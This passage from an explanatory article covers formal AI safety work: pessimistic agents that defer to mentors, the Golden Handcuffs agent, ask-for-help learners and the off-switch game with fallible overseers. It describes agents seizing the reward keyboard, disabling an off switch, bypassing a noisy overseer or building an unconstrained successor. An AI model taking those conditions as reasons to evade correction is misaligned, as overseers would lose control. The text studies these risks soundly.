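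An agent this pessimistic may be of little use. Cohen expects that it would need more observations before it started acting, and doubts whether it would be useful if it were pessimistic enough for people to be confident it was safe. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised the same concern in a comment on the post, saying that the agent may end up always deferring to the mentor. The query probability does fall to zero for every β below 1, but the theorem sets no limit on how long this takes.

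Cohen also argues that far less pessimism might prevent some of the worst behaviour. Suppose the operators reward the agent by typing numbers on a keyboard. In one world-model, the reward depends on how satisfied they are, and in another, on which keys someone presses. If the agent considered only the second, its best plan would be to seize the keyboard. But an agent that also considers the first has to allow for the possibility that this would displease the operators and earn little reward. The argument is informal, and the paper recommends taking the danger more seriously than this reassurance.

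### What the mentor must not do

The theorems assume only that the mentor's policy is on the agent's list, and a saboteur's policy can be on that list. The agent will then eventually do at least as well as the saboteur, and the precedent theorem will hold even if the saboteur blows up the plant. Cohen and Hutter therefore add the assumption that "we trust the mentor not to cause this catastrophe" when they turn the theorem into a claim about safety.

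The overall probability of the catastrophe is then at most

(1 − β)/(c_E w(μ)) + the probability that the mentor causes it during a query.

Raising β reduces the first term but probably increases the second, because a more pessimistic agent tends to leave more of the work to the mentor. No choice of β can make the agent safe if the mentor is likely to cause the catastrophe herself.

However, as Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, people need to trust such a policy only to avoid the particular outcomes they worry about. An operator who has kept the reactor at one pressure for twenty years may not be sane in Kosoy's sense, but she can still be a good mentor here. The agent will eventually earn at least as much as she does. If it is pessimistic enough, it will probably never exceed that pressure before she does, whether doing so would be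 disastrous or just more profitable.

The mentor's mistakes also mislead Cohen and Hutter's agent less directly than they might mislead Kosoy's. It keeps separate weights for world-models and mentor policies, so it learns about the world only from what happens after an action, whoever chose it. But this means it learns nothing about a danger from seeing the mentor avoid it.

The theorem covers only the action that *immediately* causes the event E. An agent could raise the pressure to just below the bursting point and then query an operator who has never seen the reactor in that state. Cohen notes that "the agent takes an action that will eventually cause E" is itself an event, so the theorem can apply to it too. But checking for it may take more computation than checking for E, and may exceed the limit.

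An example in the paper shows how the mentor can end up taking the last step. At each step, someone chooses heads, which pays 1, or tails, which pays 1/2. The mentor always decides by tossing a fair coin. Cohen and Hutter prove that their agent will choose heads more than half the time in the long run, whatever β is. Let E be the event that an observer of the choices becomes 99% sure that they favour heads. If the mentor made every choice, E would probably never happen, but with the agent it is certain to happen eventually. The precedent theorem still applies, so if β is high enough, the mentor will probably make the choice that convinces the observer. She can do this with a fair coin because the agent's earlier choices have already skewed the record towards heads.

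### After the mentor makes a mistake

Suppose running the reactor at 95 bar bursts it one day in ten. The operator runs it at 95 bar once by mistake, and it doesn't burst. The next day the agent receives a positive reward, which was impossible under the copy in which reward stops after the reactor runs at 95 bar. That copy's weight drops to zero and can never recover. Running at 95 bar now has a precedent, so the theorem no longer guarantees that the agent will avoid it.

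The agent may still avoid running the reactor at 95 bar. A world-model in which that pressure bursts the reactor one day in ten has lost only a tenth of its weight relative to one in which the pressure is harmless. If the agent still keeps the first model, it will probably avoid 95 bar, but this now depends on the weights and rewards in the particular case. If the agent did start running at 95 bar every day, the reactor would have about an even chance of lasting a week.

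A designer who expects mistakes can add some protection by making the agent more pessimistic. The agent's list also includes a world-model in which reward stops the *second* time E happens, since this only requires adding a counter. The 2020 paper does not discuss repeated events, but its proof extends to them, so a high enough β would probably stop the agent from causing E a second time. This β has to be higher than before because the model is slightly more complex and will usually have a lower initial weight. Every further mistake that the plant survives rules out another such model.

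Cohen and Hutter derive a corollary, "Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do", that at first seems to avoid the problem of mistakes. It concerns actions to which the mentor gives a probability of exactly zero. By definition, she never takes such an action, so she can never set a precedent for it. As β approaches 1, the probability that the agent never takes such an action also approaches 1.

The corollary is vacuously true for a noisily rational mentor. She gives every action a nonzero probability, so E can never happen. The consequences are milder than for Kosoy's 2019 agent, because the precedent theorem still covers other events, such as opening a particular valve.

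One could replace zero with a small threshold and let E be any action to which the mentor gives a probability below one in a million. If a program can check for this event within the limit, the precedent theorem applies to it. With ten available actions, the mentor would cause E herself less than once in 100,000 queries, so her chance of causing it over 100 queries would be at most 0.1%. But a single harmless slip, such as pressing the wrong light switch, would then count as a precedent for every rare action. The agent would still have separate protection against opening the valve if β was high enough for that narrower event.

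Cohen and Hutter (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, handle the noisy mentor better, with an agent that imitates the mentor instead of seeking reward. The agent deliberately underestimates the probability that the mentor would take each action, and queries her with the remaining probability. For example, if its low estimates are 60% for one action and 10% for another, it takes them with those probabilities and queries her the other 30% of the time. If an event would have been unlikely with the mentor acting throughout, its probability under the imitator also has an upper bound, even if the mentor had some chance of causing it.

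Cohen and colleagues show why a seemingly simpler method can fail. It trains a model to predict the mentor, then keeps a reward-seeking agent close to that model. In an unfamiliar situation, a sensible predictor gives some probability even to actions the mentor would never take, because there are too few grounds for excluding them. The agent can then choose those actions while staying fairly close to the predictor. More training data hardly helps, because simple, unprecedented events keep occurring. When the researchers fine-tuned a language model this way, the agent exploited the predictor much as they expected, with results that were bad but not catastrophic. They propose replacing the predictor with the imitator that asks for help, and change the principle to "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

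### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen's Golden Handcuffs agent, from April 2026, is similarly cautious, but it maximises expected reward over all its world-models instead of planning for the worst case. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent also considers worlds in which they can be as low as −L, where L is a large number that the designer chooses. An agent that already earns high rewards then has a lot to lose from an untested scheme. Suppose L is 999, the agent can safely earn 0.9 per step, and a new scheme would earn 1 per step unless it brings −999 forever. The scheme's expected reward per step is 1 − 1,000p, where p is the probability of the bad outcome, so the agent rejects it if p is above one in 10,000.

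Under a separate rule, the agent hands control to a mentor whenever the best expected value it can find is −1 or lower. With L = 999, this happens if every option has at least a 0.2% chance of bringing −999 forever. The agent can have several mentors. It also lets them act at random times so that it can learn from them, and starts such a period at step t with probability t^(−1/3).

One of Ebtekar and Cohen's two theorems concerns capability. At each step, it compares the agent with the best mentor among those the agent has at least some fixed chance of choosing, again starting from wherever the agent has ended up. The expected sum of the agent's squared shortfalls against that mentor over T steps grows no faster than T^(2/3) ln T, so the average squared shortfall tends to zero.

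The safety theorem applies to any event E that a program can recognise. Let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest such program. If L is at least 2^(K(E)+C), where C is a fixed constant, the part of the agent that maximises reward never causes E before a mentor has. This holds with certainty, whereas the 2020 theorem allowed a small probability of failure. The proof relies on worlds in which the reward falls to −L as soon as some short program stops running. If a short program can recognise E, the agent gives such worlds enough weight that it expects causing E to be very bad.

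A mentor is "safe" here if she never completes the catastrophic sequence of actions, whatever situation she may be in when she receives control. She does not have to be skilled at the task. But the agent may hand her a situation that it or another mentor has created, and Ebtekar and Cohen say researchers must study how feasible it is for mentors to remain safe in such situations. If there are several mentors, all of them must be safe, because the catastrophe has a precedent once any one of them causes it. Adding a skilled but reckless mentor may therefore improve the agent's performance but remove its protection.

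The mentors also have to act very often. Under the proof's bound, they may explore for up to T^(2/3) ln T/(4(1 − γ)) of the first T steps. With γ = 0.99, this is about half of the first billion steps and 7% of the first trillion. Mentors who made a fatal mistake once in 10,000 steps would almost certainly make one while exploring for that long.

The agent also hands control to a mentor when it sees no acceptable option. The expected number of such steps is at most L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/w(μ)), however long the agent runs. With L = 999, γ = 0.99 and an initial weight of 10⁻⁶ on the true world-model, the limit is about 1.4 million steps. Each extra bit in the description of the catastrophe doubles the L required, and so doubles this limit. The agent hands over control immediately after a sufficiently simple event first occurs. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest that the mentor could then take precautions,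 including shutting the agent down. She would have to judge what to do just after something unprecedented had happened, although the safety theorem requires only that she not cause a catastrophe.

A mentor's mistake weakens the protection only gradually if L is large enough. The reward-maximising part can cause the nth occurrence of E only if

n × log²(n + 1) > L × 2^(−K(E)−C).

If the right-hand side is 100 and the logarithm is base 2, E must have happened nine times before that part of the agent can cause it. If the right-hand side is below 1, the theorem does not protect against even the first occurrence.

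Ebtekar and Cohen also prove a version of "Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do" for mentors whose policies are short programs. A person's policy would presumably take an enormous number of bits to write down, so L would have to be correspondingly large. The result would also guarantee nothing for a person who might do anything.

The agent might also build a successor that lacks the handcuffs. A mentor who then took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor. Ebtekar and Cohen call this an unsolved problem.

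Nobody can run the Golden Handcuffs agent exactly as defined, because its calculations are not computable. The 2020 agent can be computed only approximately, and it is far too slow unless its world-models are very simple. AIXI Labs, an AI safety organisation that launched in July 2026, has Hutter and Ebtekar on its core team. It plans to develop and prototype safety methods based on this kind of theory, and to adapt the strongest ideas to agents built on language models.

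## Learners that promise to do about as well as the mentor

Kosoy's agent and Cohen and Hutter's agent decide when to query by weighing hypotheses about how the world works, which takes far too much computation in a complex world. Plaut and colleagues' agent instead uses similarity, imitating the mentor in situations like those it has asked about before and querying her in unfamiliar ones. The theorems guarantee only that the agent does about as well as the mentor would.

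### Surviving every step

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025, the agent faces a sequence of T situations and in each one either acts or queries the mentor. The payoff μ(x, a) is the probability that taking action a in situation x avoids catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe over all T steps. For example, an agent with payoffs of 0.9, 1 and 0.8 avoids catastrophe over three steps with probability 0.72.

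The agent never sees these payoffs, since in practice people find out whether a catastrophe has happened, not how likely it was. It learns only which action the mentor takes when it queries her. The agent's regret is the mentor's probability of surviving minus its own, over the same situations. Most learning theory requires only that the average regret per step tend to zero. Here the total must tend to zero as T grows, because small risks add up. An agent with a 1% chance of catastrophe at each step has only about a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000 steps.

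### Local generalization

To learn from past queries, the agent has to carry the mentor's answers over to new situations. Plaut and colleagues treat situations as points in a space with n dimensions, so temperature and pressure would give n = 2. Let m(x) be the mentor's action in situation x. *Local generalization* means that there is some number L such that, for any two situations x and x′,

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′).

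The left-hand side is the difference, in situation x, between taking the action the mentor would take in x and taking the one she would take in x′. Suppose L is 0.01 per degree and the operator opened a vent at 80 degrees. At 82 degrees, opening the vent is at most 0.02 worse for survival than what she would do at that temperature.

The inequality restricts the mentor as well as the world. If she keeps the vent closed at 80 degrees, where opening it would be fatal, but opens it at 80.1, the agent cannot safely apply her answer at one temperature to the other. Describing the situation differently sometimes solves the problem. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 mm and 3.1 mm across, which normally carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a good encoding would place the two spots far apart. The agent does not need to know this encoding or the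 value of L, but it must be able to measure how far a new situation is from earlier ones.

Some assumption of this kind is necessary. If every departure from the mentor's action were fatal, the agent would have to avoid every mistake. Plaut and colleagues prove that no algorithm whose query rate tends to zero can guarantee this, even if the mentor's policy comes from a simple class.

### Why too few queries can be fatal

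With local generalization alone, any algorithm whose query rate tends to zero has worst-case regret that tends to 1, the largest possible value. In the worst case, the agent is almost certain not to survive, even though the mentor is certain to.

In the proof, each situation is a random number between 0 and 1. Suppose this range is divided into 10,000 equal sections, and in each section one of two actions is perfectly safe. The other action is harmless at the edges of the section and most dangerous in the middle, where its risk is 1 in 20,000 (with L = 1). Knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help predict the safe action in the next.

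If the agent runs for a million steps and makes 1,000 queries, it learns the safe action in at most 1,000 sections and has to guess in the rest, so it is wrong on about 450,000 steps. Each wrong action carries an average 1 in 40,000 risk of death, so the agent has about a 1 in 77,000 chance of surviving. The mentor knows the safe action in every section and is certain to survive.

The number of sections has to be well above the number of queries and well below the number of steps. With a million sections, local generalization would make each wrong action so mild that even an agent that was always wrong would have at least a 61% chance of surviving.

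### Learning the mentor's policy

The agent in this example fails because the mentor's policy has no pattern that it could learn. The positive theorem assumes that the agent knows a class of policies containing the mentor's, and that this class is simple enough to learn. It covers two cases:

- The class has a finite *VC dimension*, the largest number of situations to which its policies can assign two actions in every possible combination. The distribution of situations must also not be too concentrated in any small region.
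- The class has a finite *Littlestone dimension*, the number of mistakes that an adversary choosing the situations can force on the best possible learner. The situations can then be arbitrary.

In both cases, the agent's total regret and query rate tend to zero as the horizon T grows. The basic result covers two actions, and running one copy of the learner per action extends it to more than two.

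For example, an operator might open the vent whenever the temperature exceeds some fixed value. The class of such rules has VC dimension 1, because no rule opens the vent at a lower temperature and closes it at a higher one. Its Littlestone dimension is infinite, because an adversary can always pick another temperature that the learner is still unsure about. Plaut and colleagues have a separate algorithm for one-dimensional cases like this, with explicit constants. With temperatures scaled to run from 0 to 1 and L = 1, it makes at most about 158,000 queries in a million steps, and its chance of survival is at most 0.4 percentage points below the mentor's.

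The general algorithm works as follows, in the version from the later paper:

1. The agent keeps a weight on each policy in a finite set that approximates the class. At each step it picks a policy at random, according to the weights, and looks up the action this policy proposes.
2. It searches its memory for the most similar situation in which the mentor took that same action.
3. If even this situation is further away than a threshold ε, the agent queries the mentor, takes her action and adds it to the memory. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.
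4. In familiar situations it also queries at random times, and lowers the weight of every policy that disagrees with her.

The weights limit how often the agent's action differs from the mentor's, and the distance check limits the loss from each such mistake to Lε. With one dimension, L = 1 and a horizon of 10⁸ steps, the agent makes about 100 mistakes, leaving out constants and logarithms. The threshold ε is 1/10,000, so these mistakes together lower the agent's chance of surviving by at most about 1%. The agent makes about a million queries, or one every 100 steps.

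More dimensions make the problem much harder, because the agent has to cover the whole space with queries. The bound on the share of steps with a query falls only in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)), which gives these figures (again without constants):

| Dimensions | Share of steps with a query, T = 10⁶ | Share of steps with a query, T = 10¹² | Horizon at which the share is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.1% | 10⁸ |
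| 3 | 18% | 3% | 10¹⁶ |
| 10 | 53% | 28% | 10⁴⁴ |

Plaut and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest starting the agent with a set of recorded situations, so that it does not have to cover the space by querying alone. They also say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because producing the finite set of policies takes a lot of computation.

### From survival to reward

An agent that only avoids catastrophe may accomplish little. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (*Journal of Machine Learning Research*, 2026) extends the guarantee to reward. The environment is now a Markov decision process with infinitely many states, possible traps and no resets. Local generalization applies to the probabilities of moving between states.

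Regret is the total reward the mentor would earn over T steps minus the total the agent earns, when both start from the same state and run separately. If the agent falls into a trap that the mentor would have avoided, its regret grows at every later step. Cohen and Hutter's benchmark would instead compare the agent with what the mentor could earn from inside the trap.

The proof links four learning problems by three reductions, each turning a solution to one problem into a solution to the next. It begins with a standard learner that sees the correct action after every step. Plaut and colleagues first show that this learner still works if it sees it only at random times, though it makes more mistakes. Adding the distance check then gives an agent that avoids catastrophe. Finally, they prove that any algorithm guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in this general sense also earns nearly as much as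 the mentor, without modification.

This last step works because the agent never sees the payoffs. Its behavior doesn't depend on them, so its guarantee covers every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. The proof uses payoffs that represent the chances of reaching particular groups of states. Since the agent nearly matches the mentor on all of these payoffs, it must reach states with nearly the same probabilities as she would. It also takes her action in nearly all of those states, so it earns nearly the same reward. The regret in reward is at most T + 1 times the bound on regret in the catastrophe problem. If that bound is 1%, the agent earns at most about 0.01 less per step than the mentor on average, out of a maximum of 1.

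### Recognising an unfamiliar situation

These results assume that the agent measures distances perfectly and observes the full state of the environment. Plaut and colleagues point out that detecting unfamiliar inputs reliably is an open problem in practice.

An earlier experiment shows how the detection can fail. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues trained agents in CoinRun for *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024). In this video game, agents often learn to pursue something that only coincided with the coin during training. Asking for help consistently improved the agents' performance, but those that relied on their internal state to decide when to ask did so only after making mistakes. The internal state did not seem to represent the coin at all, so a coin in an unusual place would not have looked unfamiliar. An agent can try again in a game, but asking for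 help after a mistake is useless if the agent cannot recover from it.

### What it means to match the mentor

Suppose an operator always runs the reactor at a pressure that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the plant each day. The plant survives 1,000 days with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. An agent with zero regret only matches this, so the theorem still holds even though the agent has about a 63% chance of destroying the plant in that time.

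Over 10,000 days, the operator's chance of surviving falls to about 1 in 22,000. An agent that blew up the plant on the first day would have a regret of only 1/22,000, so with a mentor like her, small regret is almost no evidence of safety. To survive 1,000 days with probability 99%, she would need a daily risk of about 1 in 100,000. To survive a million days with the same probability, she would need a daily risk of about 1 in 100 million.

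Plaut and colleagues acknowledge this. They argue that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that without one it may be better to abandon the application. They also note that their bounds apply at every horizon, so one can calculate how quickly the agent becomes unsafe even if the mentor will eventually cause a catastrophe.

Kosoy measures regret against the optimal policy, which requires more of both the agent and the mentor. Suppose the operator safely earns 0.2 a day at low pressure and never tries medium pressure, which would safely earn 0.9. An agent that copies her has a regret of 0.7 a day against the optimal policy but none against her. She is not sane in Kosoy's sense, so only Plaut and colleagues' theorem applies, and it guarantees only about 0.2 a day. Their agent cannot discover that medium pressure would earn more, because its algorithm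 does not use rewards.

### Mentors who do not follow a fixed policy

The mentor's policy must give exactly one action for each situation and belong to the class of policies the agent knows. The mentor can therefore make consistent mistakes, and the agent will copy them. If the operator always leaves a valve open in cold weather, the agent learns to do the same.

It is less clear how a designer could identify a simple class that contains an experienced operator's policy. Suppose the best policy in the class disagrees with her on 1% of steps. In the one-dimensional example with 10⁸ steps, an agent that follows it makes a million mistakes instead of about 100. Each mistake can increase regret by up to 1/10,000, so the bound on regret rises to 100, which is uninformative because regret cannot exceed 1. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) calls this kind of error irreducible,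 because neither a better algorithm nor more computation can remove it. A larger class is more likely to contain the mentor's policy, but it usually has a higher dimension, which leads to more queries and more regret.

Random slips break the assumption in another way, because the mentor may then take different actions in the same situation. Plaut and colleagues do not analyse slips, but their pseudocode shows the effects. The weights could tolerate a few slips, since each disagreement lowers a policy's weight without eliminating the policy. The memory is more fragile because it keeps a mistaken action permanently. If the operator opens a dangerous valve by mistake at 80 degrees and nothing happens, the agent stores her action, and the distance check will allow it whenever a policy later proposes opening the valve at about 80 degrees.

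A slip by the mentor can also be fatal immediately, because the agent queries the mentor in unfamiliar situations and does whatever the mentor says. If the agent made all of the roughly 10,000 queries that the bound allows in the one-dimensional example, a fatal slip rate of 1 in 10,000 would more likely than not destroy the plant.

Where mistakes are recoverable, a learner can do better than a mentor who slips. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, consider an expert who makes a random mistake with some probability at each step. They compare the learner to the same expert without the slips. If the learner only studies recordings of the expert, the number it needs grows exponentially with the length of the task. For a 100-step task with slips on 20% of steps, the exponential factor exceeds a billion. If the learner can try the task and ask the expert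 about each state it reaches, the number of attempts it needs grows only with the square of the length. An earlier paper, *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (2023), also limits how often a learner has to query a noisy expert.

However, Sriraman and colleagues let the learner start again after each attempt, which an agent that falls into a trap cannot do. The agent could instead ask the operator the same question several times before acting, if the plant can wait. If each answer independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, the majority of three answers will be wrong only 2.8% of the time. Repeating the question would not help if the operator is tired and makes the same mistake three times.

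### Tired mentors

Tiredness changes the mentor's policy over time, and the effect can be large. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The share of healthy cases they correctly identified fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning.

A designer could add the time since the start of the shift to the description of the situation. The operator's policy might then be fixed again, with one action for each combination of plant state and hour. But each dimension added this way multiplies by 10,000 the horizon needed to bring the query share down to 1%. The benchmark also includes the decisions she makes when tired, so an agent that matches her at the end of a shift is only matching her worst performance.

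The agent's own queries may tire the mentor. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) simulates experts whose accuracy depends on how many cases they have already handled. One expert's accuracy starts at 90%, rises to 100% and then declines towards 70%. The paper's system tracks this workload and limits the share of cases it hands over to the expert. It was more accurate than methods that assume the expert's accuracy is constant, when the machine handled the same share of cases. The Markov decision process of Plaut and colleagues cannot represent this effect, because the next state depends only on the current state and the action, not on whether the agent queried.

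Mou and colleagues' system receives a record of whether the expert's recent answers were correct and hands fewer cases to her when her accuracy drops. In tests with simulated experts on images, chest X-rays and hate speech, it outperformed a system that ignored time. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) goes further with a system that learns to correct an expert's answers. For instance, if an expert always overestimates a quantity by 0.2, subtracting 0.2 gives the right value.

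Such methods need to receive the right answer later. Plaut and colleagues' agent never receives it, so it cannot distinguish a mentor who has become careless from one who has found a better way to work. Checking answers afterwards also helps little when a mistake is fatal.

### More than one mentor

Two operators who alternate shifts may act differently in the same situation. If the agent's description of the situation includes who is on duty, the two operators can count as a single mentor with a fixed policy. The agent then has to match their combined record. If the night operator takes the 1 in 1,000 risk each night and the day operator takes none, an agent that copies both has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 nights.

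Ebtekar and Cohen's safety result requires every mentor to be safe. They suggest that more adventurous mentors could help their agent achieve more, as long as formal verification can show that those mentors are safe.

More mentors do not help if they all miss the same thing. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) proves this with a learner that repeatedly chooses between two options and receives feedback from any number of sources. Suppose people would truly prefer one option to a reference 60% of the time and the other 50% of the time, but every source answers by tossing a coin. The learner cannot tell which option is better, however many sources it consults. Either option could be the better one, and in at least one of those two cases the learner picks the worse option at least half the time. Over 1,000 rounds, its total regret in that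 case is at least 50.

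## The off-switch game with a rational overseer and with a noisy one

Plaut and colleagues' agent queries its mentor in unfamiliar situations, however careless the mentor is, but the agent in the off-switch game waits for its overseer only if it expects to gain by waiting. How competent the overseer must be therefore depends on what the agent already believes. In the chemical plant, an agent that sees raising the pressure as an even bet will wait for any supervisor who is right more than half the time. An agent that is 99% sure the step is harmless will bypass a supervisor who is right 97% of the time.

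### The agent's three options

The agent moves first. With U again standing for what the action is really worth to the overseer, the payoffs are as follows:

| Agent's choice | If the overseer would allow the action | If she would veto it |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Propose and wait | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The overseer knows U but cannot write down her preferences completely and correctly, so the agent has only a probability distribution over U. "Acting at once" covers anything that bypasses her, such as disabling the off switch. In an interview with Filan (2021), the paper's lead author explained that the agent has this option because the aim was to measure its incentive to accept oversight, which is only possible if it could also avoid oversight.

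In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares and colleagues tried to adjust an agent's utility function so that it would let people switch it off. At best, this made the agent indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' agent has a positive incentive to leave the switch working because it treats the overseer's choice as evidence about U. In most models of reinforcement learning, an agent can ignore its uncertainty about the reward and use the average, because nothing it does will teach it more about what the reward should be. In the off-switch game, the agent can learn more about the reward from the overseer's veto.

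Let π(U) be the probability that the overseer allows an action worth U. If the agent waits, it gets U with probability π(U) and 0 otherwise. Its best alternative is to act at once if the expected value of U is positive, and to switch itself off if not. The incentive to defer is therefore

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0),

where E is the average over the agent's beliefs about U. This is the same as the smaller of two quantities:

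- E[−U(1 − π(U))], the advantage of waiting over acting at once, which comes entirely from vetoes;
- E[Uπ(U)], the advantage of waiting over switching off, which comes entirely from approvals.

So Δ is positive only if the agent expects the actions she vetoes to be harmful on average and those she allows to be beneficial on average.

### A rational overseer

A rational overseer allows the action if U is zero or more and vetoes it otherwise. Let G be the expected gain from the good cases, meaning their probability times their average value, and let L be the expected loss from the bad cases. Acting at once is worth G − L. Waiting for a rational overseer is worth G, because she lets every good case through and stops every bad one. Subtracting the best alternative gives

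Δ = G − max(G − L, 0) = min(G, L).

This proves Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' first theorem. Neither G nor L can be negative, so the agent never loses by waiting. If the agent thinks the action might be good and might be bad, G and L are both positive, and waiting is strictly better than either alternative.

In the plant, G is 0.8 × 10 = 8 and L is 0.2 × 20 = 4. Waiting is worth 8 and acting at once is worth 4, so Δ is 4.

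Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through an example by Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. It believes the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average, and asking first is worth 18. If the range is instead −10 to 90, Rob is 90% sure she wants the hotel, and the averages are 40 for booking without asking and 40.5 for asking first. Asking is still better, but only by 0.5, and the game assumes that asking has no downside. If the interruption were worse for Alice than a loss of 0.5, Rob would do better to book without asking.

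### Deference and the value of information

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their theorem to a well-known result about information. The statistician I. J. Good proved in a 1967 paper that someone who can learn something for free before making a decision should never expect to be worse off for it. They can always ignore what they learn, and sometimes it will lead them to a better choice.

As Neth sets out, Good's theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, that learning changes neither its options nor its preferences, and that the agent is certain it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. These conditions may fail even if the overseer is perfect. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case, as many people do, may sensibly refuse information because it could be misleading. Exact Bayesian updating is also computationally intractable, so a realistic agent should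 allow for some chance that it will update wrongly. Neth argues that, however small this chance is, there is some situation in which the agent should turn down free information. The examples that follow assume that the agent meets Good's conditions.

Waiting for an overseer also differs from gathering information. In Good's theorem, the agent learns something and then makes its own decision. In the off-switch game, the overseer decides, and the agent cannot overrule a veto it believes is a mistake. This makes no difference if she is rational, because the agent would never want to overrule her. If she makes mistakes, though, the agent may benefit from hearing her opinion but not from being bound by her veto, and Δ can be negative.

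The game also assumes that the agent can learn about U only from the overseer's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with another source of information might disable its off switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. For example, Rob might look through Alice's past bookings.

### A normally distributed belief

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plot Δ for an agent whose belief about U is a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For a rational overseer, the formula is

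Δ = σφ(μ/σ) − |μ|Φ(−|μ|/σ).

Here φ(z) = e^(−z²/2)/√(2π) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the area under that curve to the left of z. The formula follows from Δ = min(G, L). If μ is positive, L is smaller, and calculating the expected loss from the part of the bell curve below zero gives the right-hand side. If μ is negative, the same calculation gives G.

The agent's belief in the plant has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 12. A normal belief with the same mean and standard deviation gives Δ = 12 × 0.377 − 4 × 0.369, or about 3.05, compared with 4 for the two-outcome belief. The incentive falls quickly as the agent becomes surer. With the mean still at 4, Δ is 0.33 for a standard deviation of 4 and only 0.017 for a standard deviation of 2. The incentive is largest when the agent has no idea whether to act, and with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of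 12, Δ is 4.8.

With a rational overseer, Δ never falls below zero, so even the agent with a Δ of 0.017 will wait. But even a low rate of overseer mistakes can eliminate an incentive this small.

### An overseer who makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a fallible overseer as noisily rational. She allows an action worth U with probability

π(U) = 1/(1 + e^(−U/b)),

where b is her noise level, in the same units as U. If b is close to zero, she is practically rational. As b grows, her decisions approach coin flips. In between, a plant supervisor with b = 10 wrongly vetoes the +10 step 27% of the time, but she wrongly allows the −20 step, where more is at stake, only 12% of the time.

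For the plant agent, waiting for this supervisor is worth 0.8 × 10 × 0.73 − 0.2 × 20 × 0.12, or about 5.4. That is less than the 8 it would get with a perfect supervisor but more than the 4 it would get by acting at once, so it still waits. It stops waiting when b reaches about 19, where the supervisor vetoes the good step 37% of the time and allows the bad one 26% of the time.

For a normal belief, their second theorem splits the incentive into two parts:

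Δ = σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ|Pr(C).

C is the event that the overseer *corrects* the agent, meaning she overrides its best guess. If μ is positive, the agent would have acted, so a correction is a veto. If μ is negative, the agent would have switched itself off, so a correction is an approval. If corrections had nothing to do with U, they would reduce utility by |μ|Pr(C) on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such corrections to lightning striking the machine.

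The other part measures how much the overseer's corrections depend on U. π′(U) is the slope of her policy, or how much more likely she is to allow an action if it is worth slightly more. The steeper the slope over the range of values the agent considers possible, the better she distinguishes good actions from bad ones. The average slope is multiplied by σ² because there is more to distinguish when the possible values are more spread out. If the average slope is negative, so that she tends to veto the better actions, Δ is negative and the agent will not wait.

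The proof uses a standard identity for normal distributions, E[U f(U)] = μE[f(U)] + σ²E[f′(U)] for any smooth function f. Replacing f with π gives the value of waiting as μE[π(U)] + σ²E[π′(U)]. If μ is positive, subtracting μ, the value of acting at once, leaves −μ(1 − E[π(U)]) + σ²E[π′(U)], where 1 − E[π(U)] is the probability of a veto. If μ is negative, the alternative is worth 0, so there is nothing to subtract, and E[π(U)] is the probability of a correction.

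For a noisily rational overseer, the average slope is E[π(U)(1 − π(U))]/b. It can be small either because b is large or because she is predictable. If she vetoes nearly everything, π(U) is close to zero throughout, and her veto gives little information about the action in question.

The table shows both parts for a normal belief with mean 4 and standard deviation 12.

| Noise level b | Benefit of informed corrections, σ²E[π′] | Cost if corrections were random, \|μ\|Pr(C) | Δ |
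|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (rational) | 4.53 | 1.48 | 3.05 |
| 10 | 2.74 | 1.69 | 1.05 |
| 20 | 1.65 | 1.82 | −0.17 |
| ∞ (coin flip) | 0 | 2.00 | −2.00 |

As the overseer gets noisier, the harm from her corrections rises only a little, from 1.48 to 2. Most of the damage comes from losing the benefit. In the first row, the theorem gives the same result as the formula for a rational overseer.

In the last row, she allows every action with probability 1/2. The slope is zero and she corrects the agent half the time, so

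Δ = −|μ|/2.

An agent that expects its action to be worth 4 would expect only 2 if it let a fair coin decide whether to act. The same reasoning applies to any overseer whose decision is unrelated to U. If she allows every action with probability p, waiting is worth p times the value of acting, which is never more than the better of acting and switching off.

If μ is zero, the term that counts against waiting is also zero, and the agent waits for any noisily rational overseer, however noisy, because it has no best guess for her to spoil. More uncertainty also favors waiting when μ is not zero. With b = 20, doubling the standard deviation from 12 to 24 raises Δ from −0.17 to about 3.7, so the agent waits for an overseer it would otherwise have bypassed.

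### An agent that is certain, and a toddler in a car

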